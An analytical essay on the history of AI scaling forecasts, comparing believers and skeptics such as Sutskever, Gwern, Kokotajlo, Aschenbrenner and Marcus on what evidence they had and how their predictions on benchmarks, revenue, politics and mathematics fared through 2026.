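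So the believer with perhaps the best private evidence made poor specific forecasts, and most of his evidence concerned games and robots. His June 2017 update called self-play, in which programs improve by competing against each other, a key path to AGI, and Brockman told Musk in January 2018 that it was a "credible path." Language became prominent only in December 2018, when Altman reported fast progress and hoped that OpenAI could generate short stories and build a good dialogue bot the next year. GPT-2 was writing stories two months later. OpenAI had probably done much of its training by December, so Altman was partly describing work in progress.

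These records come from a lawsuit, and each side chose what to publish. OpenAI blacked out parts of its emails, and GeekWire describes Musk's exhibits as a partial record selected to support his claims. The dispute was mostly about money and control, so either side could have left out a relevant technical memo. Amodei wrote early OpenAI memos on computers kept off the internet to prevent hacking, according to The Information. If he wrote the "big blob" memo that way, that could explain why outsiders still know it only from his interviews.

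Court testimony relies on memory, which can be wrong. *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman* reports Brockman's testimony that the Dota victory convinced everyone at OpenAI that compute was the key resource. The victory came on August 11, 2017, but Sutskever had already argued for compute in June, and OpenAI dates its own realization to early 2017. The win may have persuaded the remaining doubters, but it can't have been the source of the idea.

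### Before GPT-3, mostly a better reading

If private data had been the believers' main advantage, the organizations best able to produce it should have believed in scaling first. In July 2017 OpenAI had 600 GPUs. Sutskever estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000 and Facebook's AI laboratory 15,000 to 20,000. These are a rival's estimates, but even if they were several times too high, Google, whose researchers had read the same papers, could have run OpenAI's experiments long before OpenAI did.

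Amodei gave Patel an example of people disagreeing about the same results. Many researchers saw robotics as a counterexample to scaling because larger models hadn't solved it. Amodei thought robotics had too little data, and within the data available he found the same steady improvement as in speech. He said others were trying to solve the problem in front of them and looking "vertically instead of horizontally." He couldn't explain why he looked at it differently, and thought it might have been random.

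Not everyone with an inside view of OpenAI became a believer either. Sherwood News describes an email thread from August 2017 to January 2018 in which skeptical Microsoft executives discussed Altman's request for discounts on cloud computing worth hundreds of millions of dollars. In 2019 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Bill Gates and chief executive Satya Nadella that he had been "highly dismissive" of OpenAI and DeepMind while they competed at games. Windows Central reports that he became more interested when OpenAI turned to language, and Microsoft then invested its first $1 billion. New evidence, rather than the general argument for scale, seems to have persuaded him.

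Musk believed in compute but drew a different conclusion from it. Nine days after Altman's update on language, he wrote that OpenAI had a 0% chance of being relevant next to Google "without a dramatic change in execution and resources." He said that even several hundred million dollars wouldn't be enough and that OpenAI needed billions a year immediately. Microsoft's money was arguably a dramatic change, so nobody can mark his forecast as wrong. Musk was right that AI would become very expensive, but he greatly overestimated the cost of the next important result, GPT-3, which took only about $5 million of computing by Gwern's estimate.

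OpenAI's staff had some better data. For about nine months in 2019, they could use the full GPT-2 while the public had only smaller versions. Amodei told Patel in 2026 that when he gave the model a list of house prices and floor areas, it continued the pattern by doing a crude linear regression (fitting a straight line to the numbers). GPT-2 had never seen that exact task. This was an early sign of few-shot learning that a reader of published benchmark scores would have missed.

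People who can run a model can also see progress that doesn't show up in its test scores. In his 2023 interview with Patel, Amodei said that a model's probability of answering a sum correctly may rise from one in a million to one in a thousand long before it gets the sum right. Even with this access, he called specific abilities "very hard to predict." He also said he had been wrong about most things, and that being right about 10% of them puts a person well ahead of most others.

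Outsiders could reach similar conclusions from public evidence. The forum commenter who guessed GPT-3's size and year in March 2019 needed only the GPT-2 announcement. Gwern's 2020 essay relied on Baidu's study, the scaling law paper, "AI and Compute" and the graphs in the GPT-3 paper, all of which were public.

Gwern also used GPT-3 to write poetry and humor once OpenAI opened it to selected users, and thought nothing in the published scores would lead anyone to expect such creative output. These early users had better data about GPT-3 than people who had only read the paper. Skeptics could also test the model early, as Marcus and Davis first did through the game AI Dungeon.

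Before GPT-3, the believers' advantage over the rest of the field came mostly from how they interpreted the evidence, though those at OpenAI also had some extra data. The advantage was narrow, because they were right that the next, larger model was worth paying for, but Sutskever's private forecasts of particular results mostly failed.

### Seven months with GPT-4

OpenAI says GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, seven months before its release. During those months OpenAI's staff and a growing number of outside testers knew roughly what the public was trying to forecast.

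One of them forecast in both the Hypermind contest and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, but withdrew from the MMLU question and some others after learning GPT-4's result "many months before the public." The tournament asked for the best MMLU score by 2024, so this person knew the answer would be at least GPT-4's 86.4%. The tournament's superforecasters thought the score AI eventually reached was very unlikely. If this person had stayed in and given 99%, the gap between the forecasts would have looked like a huge difference in skill.

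Other readers disagreed about whether withdrawing was right. One argued that people with inside knowledge should be welcome in prediction markets because they make the forecasts more accurate. Another replied that OpenAI's employees and testers had promised confidentiality, and that using a secret in a market breaks that promise just as publishing it would. Including insiders may give the public better forecasts, but it makes a market's scores much less useful for identifying good forecasters.

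News of GPT-4 reached skeptics too. By the time Marcus made his seven predictions in December 2022, he knew several people who had tried it. The Decoder noted that participants in a grant program OpenAI was running with Microsoft probably already had access. Marcus based his warnings about errors on the theory that GPT-4 would be bigger than GPT-3 but have much the same design, and therefore the same weaknesses. If his contacts had also told him about its mistakes, his predictions deserve less credit.

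The start of this period helps explain the 2023 benchmark results. Steinhardt registered his forecasts on July 17, 2022, before GPT-4 had finished training, and the Metaculus forecasts in his comparison are from the same day. Hypermind's forecasts closed on August 14. Its forecasters had four more weeks of news and could read Steinhardt's published reasoning, yet they did much worse on MMLU. Steinhardt and Metaculus therefore probably did better because they interpreted the available information better. This is the clearest example of this in the period, although it rests on one benchmark, and a few Metaculus users could have heard about GPT-4's progress during training.

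Later forecasts are harder to interpret. GPT-4 had been finished for about four months when Katz made his bar exam forecast, and for about five when Caplan made his midterm bet with Barnett. GPT-4 soon got an A on the midterm, but nothing in the wager's history suggests that Barnett knew how good the model was when he made the bet.

The table lists the evidence that could have informed each main forecast. "None known" means that the public record shows no sign of private evidence, though some may have existed.

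| Forecast | Date | Private evidence | Where the forecaster worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum guess about GPT-3's size | March 2019 | None known | Unknown |
| Gwern's scaling essay | 2020 | Early use of GPT-3 | Unknown |
| Kokotajlo's story of 2022 to 2026 | August 2021 | None known | Center on Long-Term Risk, London |
| Steinhardt on MATH and MMLU | July 2022 | None known | Berkeley |
| Metaculus on MATH and MMLU | July 2022 | None known | Many places |
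| OpenAI on GPT-4's programming score | Before August 2022 | Smaller models trained for the purpose | San Francisco |
| Katz on the bar exam | December 2022 | None known, though GPT-4 existed | Chicago |
| Marcus's seven predictions | December 2022 | Reports from GPT-4 testers | New York University (emeritus) |

### Did it matter where people lived?

Of the forecasters in the table who did well, only Steinhardt and OpenAI's staff clearly worked in the Bay Area. Kokotajlo wrote his story before he joined OpenAI, when his employer was based in London, though he may have lived elsewhere. Gwern Branwen's location in 2020 isn't public. He explains in *Dwarkesh Patel Interview* that even the published version of a 2024 in-person interview is a re-enactment, made to avoid releasing audio or video.

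Many of the earliest believers lived far from San Francisco. Gwern writes that in 2010 only a few "diehard connectionists," people who thought intelligence could come from large networks of simple units, expected the rise of deep learning. Gwern names Moravec, who was in Pittsburgh; Jürgen Schmidhuber, in Switzerland; Sutskever, in Toronto; and Legg, in London. Gwern also names Amodei, but he doesn't belong on the list, because he told Patel that the AI of the 2000s had looked far from working to him and that he formed his view of scaling between 2014 and 2017. Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, worked in Alberta.

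The Bay Area also had many people who doubted or underestimated scaling. The researchers who created MATH doubted that scale alone would solve it, and most of them worked at Berkeley. Yudkowsky's institute is also in Berkeley. Karpathy was a founding member of OpenAI but came late to scaling. Google Brain, an hour's drive from OpenAI, had far more hardware but didn't build GPT-3. People at the two laboratories lived in the same region, read the same papers and sometimes changed jobs between them, so location can't explain why OpenAI bet on scaling and Google Brain didn't.

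These examples show that people outside San Francisco could also see what was coming, but they don't rule out a correlation between living there and believing in scaling. If, say, half of all scaling believers but only a tenth of AI researchers lived in the Bay Area in 2019, then living there was a useful clue to someone's views, despite the exceptions. The 2022 survey of language researchers offers only a rough comparison. Respondents in the United States were about twice as likely as those in Europe to think that a model trained on text alone could understand language, but that question isn't about scaling, and the results don't distinguish San Francisco from Boston.

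Living nearby may have helped people meet. Amodei first noticed scaling at Baidu's laboratory in Sunnyvale, in Silicon Valley. His conversation with Sutskever just before OpenAI started seems to have changed how he interpreted results he already had. Such a conversation could have happened at a conference anywhere, but it was more likely between people who worked in the same area.

Forecasters' employers probably mattered more than their location. OpenAI gave its staff access to GPT-2 before the public had it, enough money to test their theory, and seven months with GPT-4 before its release. As the smaller company, it also had more reason than Google to risk a lot on one enormous language model. A former employee who now forecasts from public information no longer has these advantages.

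Outsiders could publish and argue about forecasts in the online community, and a few became famous through it. Its members didn't converge on one view of scaling, though. nostalgebraist and Gwern read many of the same posts but expected very different things from larger models. Amodei had read some of Yudkowsky's early writing and still thought AI was a long way off until he saw neural networks start to work.

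Theory explains more of the pattern among outsiders. Gwern, Kokotajlo and the forum commenter all started by assuming that scale would keep improving the models, and asked what would follow. Most skeptics started with something the models couldn't do and asked what new method would fix it. Before GPT-3, people could make the scaling assumption without private data or living in San Francisco, but they had to be willing to trust a short trend that most experts thought would soon end.

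## Whether the same forecasters did as well after GPT-4

Trusting a short trend worked from GPT-2 to GPT-4, but it could have worked by luck, and later forecasts offer a way to find out. If a thousand people each call ten coin flips, about eleven of them will get nine or more right. On the next ten flips those eleven will average five, like everyone else. Someone who could really tell how the coin would land would keep getting nine. Most forecasters have some skill and some luck, so after an unusually good round they should fall part of the way back to the average:

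expected second score = average + r × (first score − average)

Here r is the share of the differences between forecasters that comes from lasting skill. Suppose the average forecaster gets 50% right and a famous one got 90%. The famous forecaster should get about 70% next time if r is 0.5, and 50% if r is zero.

The period after GPT-4 may not be a new test of these forecasters. AI kept improving, so anyone who always predicts fast progress would look accurate again. Questions about politics, or about changes in the speed or cause of AI progress, are better tests.

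Few people made public forecasts both before and after GPT-4, but Kokotajlo, Marcus and Cotra did. Aschenbrenner's best-known forecasts date from 2024, so they test the believers' method more than whether any one believer's earlier success continued.

### Aschenbrenner's essay

*Situational Awareness* predicted in June 2024 that compute and algorithms would each keep improving about threefold a year. At that rate, the best models by 2027 would be as far ahead of GPT-4 as GPT-4 was of GPT-2, and might do the work of an AI researcher.

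*A Two-Year Scorecard*, a forum post from June 2026, grades eight of the essay's predictions. It marks three as on track: the threefold growth rates, models that outdo college graduates at knowledge work, and enormous spending on data centers, which exceeded Aschenbrenner's projections. It marks as wrong his prediction that open-source models would fade and leave American companies with a lasting lead, since Chinese models that anyone can download were only three to six months behind. The other four, including AGI by 2027, were still undecided. The grades are rough and come from one person, who runs a website that tracks the essay and says that AI probably wrote more than 30% of the post.

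The scorecard gave Aschenbrenner no credit for revenue, because he had sketched AI sales of about $100 billion a year by mid-2026 and actual sales seemed well short of that. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), a review of 18 months of forecasts, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together reached that rate in July. If Aschenbrenner meant a single company, he was still too early, since Anthropic's annual rate was about $65 billion in September.

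*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026), a more detailed review, finds that most of the technical forecasts succeeded and most of the political ones failed. Aschenbrenner expected models to become much more capable once they could think about a problem for longer, and OpenAI released o1, its first model of this kind, three months later. The best model at the time scored 60% on a test of graduate-level science, and he expected models to master it within "the next generation or two." By May 2026 the top score was 94.3%. He also said that electricity would limit data centers more than chips would, about six months before this became a common view.

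Dubach thinks a reader of industry analysts could have pieced together most of these forecasts, but credits Aschenbrenner with combining them into one story with dates. Inside knowledge may explain part of Aschenbrenner's success. Dubach argues that even the laboratories had not agreed on longer reasoning when the essay appeared. But Aschenbrenner worked at OpenAI until that spring, and OpenAI was almost certainly developing o1 by then. Of his correct forecasts, the one about longer reasoning is therefore the weakest evidence that he read public information well.

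On politics, Aschenbrenner expected the US government to absorb the leading laboratories by 2027 or 2028, Congress to provide trillions of dollars, and democracies to form a coalition. None of this had happened by May 2026, though some of his deadlines had not yet passed. He also expected tighter controls on chip exports, but the government loosened them. He couldn't answer these questions by extrapolating the growth of compute, and he did much worse on them. Gwern's record before GPT-4 had the same weakness.

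Aschenbrenner's investment fund is another test, because a profit requires knowing something that prices don't already reflect. Varun (2026) reports in a blog post, *On Leopold Aschenbrenner*, that the fund had gained 439% in 2026 before its crash. It then lost 65% after fees in the third quarter, according to Dina (2026) in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*. Together, these figures still leave a gain of about 89% for the year (5.39 × 0.35 = 1.89). Lutz (2026) gives the estimated loss for July alone in *A 25-year-old AI investor lost $30 billion betting on AI*.

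Aschenbrenner blamed "an arrogant West Coast attitude" toward investors in the East who held different views. His earlier gains suggest he understood AI's growth better than the market, though those gains came from the same trend as his forecasts. The loss shows that he could be right about AI and still misjudge how much he could safely bet on it. In his November letter to investors, he predicts superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, in 2028.

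### AI 2027 and its authors' grades

Kokotajlo is the best case for a repeat test, since his reputation came from *What 2026 Looks Like*. *AI 2027*, which he and four others published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent during 2027. The five considered 2027 the most likely single year, but a note added that November explains that their median dates were somewhat later.

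*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares the pace of actual events with the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. If a measure takes a year to rise as much as the scenario predicted for six months, the pace is 50%. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated the overall pace for 2025 at about 65%, then raised it to about 75% in July 2026 after more data came in. They were grading their own work, but they used the less favorable of two ways to average the results.

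The largest miss was on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. In the scenario, the best score rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score reached only 74.5%. The authors also expected AI to speed up research more than it did. But they came close on OpenAI's annualized revenue (the current rate of sales projected over a year), forecasting $18 billion when it reached about $20 billion. They correctly expected personal assistants that order food or book trips to struggle, while coding agents became much more useful.

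One grade depends on which of two forecasts is used. METR, a group that tests AI models, measures the length of coding task that a model can complete 80% of the time, based on how long the task takes a person. Progress on this measure was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the authors' forecasting model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve in their published graph, which contained an error. Readers in 2025 saw the graph, so the lower figure is the fairer grade.

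In 2026 the error changed direction. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened their forecasts slightly further. Three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI had caused roughly 80% of the acceleration.

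From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI was multiplying the speed of progress by 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of the scenario. Kokotajlo's August forecast, the most aggressive on the team, had given this less than a 4% chance. All of them now think AI will probably reach the point in 2027 where a company would rather lose its human researchers than its AI ones.

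The surprise may be smaller than it looks, because METR would have accepted any figure from 1.3 to 3 for the total acceleration. At the low end, the scenario would be neither running very late nor five months behind reality.

Kokotajlo underestimated algorithmic progress in 2021, then expected too much progress for 2025 and too little for 2026. Errors in both directions suggest that he was trying to estimate the speed of progress rather than defend a position. He graded most of these errors in public. They also show how uncertain his dates are, since a few months of news can move them by a year or more.

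### Marcus's predictions for GPT-5 and after

In 2025, Marcus reissued his seven GPT-4 predictions for GPT-5. The safest ones held again. GPT-5 still made foolish errors and invented facts, and nobody had solved alignment.

Marcus did worse with the prediction that had been most doubtful in 2023, that developers wouldn't be able to connect a model's output reliably to other programs. Coding agents depend on this connection to read files, run software and react to the results. According to Lifland and Kokotajlo, Anthropic's coding agent was earning more than $500 million a year by September 2025, about a month after GPT-5 came out. Such agents do fail, but customers were paying for a product that Marcus's prediction implied would be too unreliable to build.

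Marcus's yearly lists of predictions are broader. In *Review of past predictions*, he calls his seven main predictions for 2024 "pretty much right on the money," with OpenAI's o3 as a possible exception. That exception matters because he had predicted no massive advance in 2024. No model called GPT-5 appeared that year, but o3 made a large jump on Chollet's ARC puzzles in December. Marcus also admits that he was "flat out wrong about investors," who had just valued OpenAI at more than $150 billion.

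Marcus made 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 and, in *six or seven predictions for ai 2026*, counts 16 as correct. At least nine of the 17 say that something will "continue," such as copyright lawsuits, made-up facts or weak American regulation. A rule that always predicts no change would have scored nearly as well. The tournaments showed that this rule is hard to beat, but following it takes little knowledge of AI.

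Other predictions were more informative. He was right that no system would complete more than four of the tasks in his wager with Brundage that year, according to the independent grading in *2025 in AI predictions*. He was also right to doubt general-purpose agents. In *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, Newport describes how OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spent 14 minutes failing to choose an item from a menu on a real estate website.

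Some well-known believers did badly in 2025. Early that year, Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, which *2025 in AI predictions* grades as false in the sense that matters. Most of the 2025 forecasts it collected were too optimistic, but it warns that people who expect little to happen rarely publish forecasts for the year ahead.

### Research mathematics

The largest test for the skeptics came from mathematics. A December 2024 survey asked more than 1,000 published AI researchers when AI would solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. The median answer was about 2054, according to Todd. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said that world-class AI mathematicians would probably emerge within a year, a forecast Marcus called "pure fantasy."

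On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium problems, that he had found with the company's model Claude. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that volunteers who maintain Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, certified it the next day. One forecaster in *2025 in AI predictions* had given a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. The proof came about a year later than that forecast and about 28 years earlier than the median researcher's.

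In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but argued that it shows little about AI in general. He stressed that an exceptional mathematician had guided Claude for months, which is true of the Riemann proof but not of AI mathematics as a whole. In October OpenAI released 377 mathematical results, and Torres notes that most came from a single prompt.

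His other argument is better. Lean can check each step of a model's proof, and volunteers have spent years writing a library of more than two million lines for it. Medicine and business have nothing like this. Marcus had said in 2024 that methods relying on checkable answers would help mathematics more than other fields. He has been right about that so far, but he badly underestimated how far progress would go.

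Marcus was also largely right that larger pretraining runs (the initial training on text) wouldn't be enough. Lifland and Kokotajlo's best guess in February 2026, which they called very uncertain, was that no leading company had done a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5 a year earlier. Models still improved, partly through reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and software that lets them work as agents. Aschenbrenner had listed improvements of this kind in 2024 as a reason to expect rapid progress. He and Marcus agreed that pretraining had to be combined with other methods, but disagreed about how hard those methods would be to find. Aschenbrenner was right about the difficulty.

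### People who extrapolated in public

By 2025 many more people were extrapolating from trends in AI progress. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people, mostly recruited through a newsletter and social media, forecast AI results for the end of that year. Half expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

| Measure | When the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
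|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

OpenAI's announcement of o3 raised the FrontierMath record to 24%, which gave some forecasters a better starting point than the table suggests. Even so, these are good forecasts, and much better than Hypermind's for 2022. On Cybench, some people hadn't extended the existing trend, and others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores that made their models look dangerous. The revenue forecast was low by almost half, even though this group was unusually optimistic about AI.

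People who expected human-level machines by 2030 were slightly less accurate in forecasting the next year than those who expected them later, but the difference could easily be chance. The survey doesn't show how a committed skeptic would have done, because 90% of the respondents expected such machines by 2040.

Cotra, who had greatly underestimated the speed of algorithmic progress in her 2020 report, came third in that survey. In January 2026 she made ten new predictions for the year, five that she thought were about 80% likely and five about 20% likely. She reviewed them in August on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), with help from two AI models.

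| Field | About 80% likely | About 20% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: done | A new strategy game as well as a practiced top player: not done |
| Logistics | Organize a child's party: unclear | Organize a 100-guest wedding: far off |
| Video | A coherent four-minute story: close | A ten-minute film of festival quality: possible by December |
| Making games | A simple visual novel: probably done | Ten hours of excellent text adventure: not done |
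| Mathematics | The hardest 2026 olympiad problem: done | A paper fit for a top journal: done "in spirit" |

Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30 to 50% faster than she had expected, with mathematics furthest ahead and logistics and video about on schedule. This pattern fits Marcus's point about checkable answers. A rough count supports the lower end of her estimate. Her probabilities implied that five of the ten milestones would happen by December (5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2), or about three by mid-August at an even pace. About four had happened by then. If only one or two more happen by the end of the year, her original probabilities will look about right.

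### How far the gap closed

On FrontierMath, a survey of people who were used to extrapolating AI progress produced a much better forecast than a broader panel did, even though the panel had at least six more months of evidence. The survey's median forecast, made around the start of 2025, almost exactly matched the 40% score reached by the end of that year. In August 2025 Todd joined the panel, which included AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. He forecast 32% for the end of 2026 and was more optimistic than most of the panel, but the score reached 94% by September 2026.

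In Todd's wider comparison, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, while AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were usually slightly too optimistic. Developments they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. Todd ranks *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts, although people had treated it as extreme. Even *AI 2027* forecast that the largest AI company would be earning only $38 billion a year in September 2026, well below Anthropic's actual figure.

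Non-believers who had started to extrapolate therefore forecast as well as believers did, while many who hadn't still did worse. Believers remained better at forecasting benchmarks and revenue, but not politics, and like the others they failed to foresee how fast AI would progress in mathematics. Todd had given only a 7% chance to a Millennium-level result by the end of 2027.

Extrapolation also became harder. Progress had sped up in 2024, so by early 2025 a forecaster could extend either the older, slower trend or the newer, faster one. Todd often chose a number halfway between the two, but the faster trend continued.
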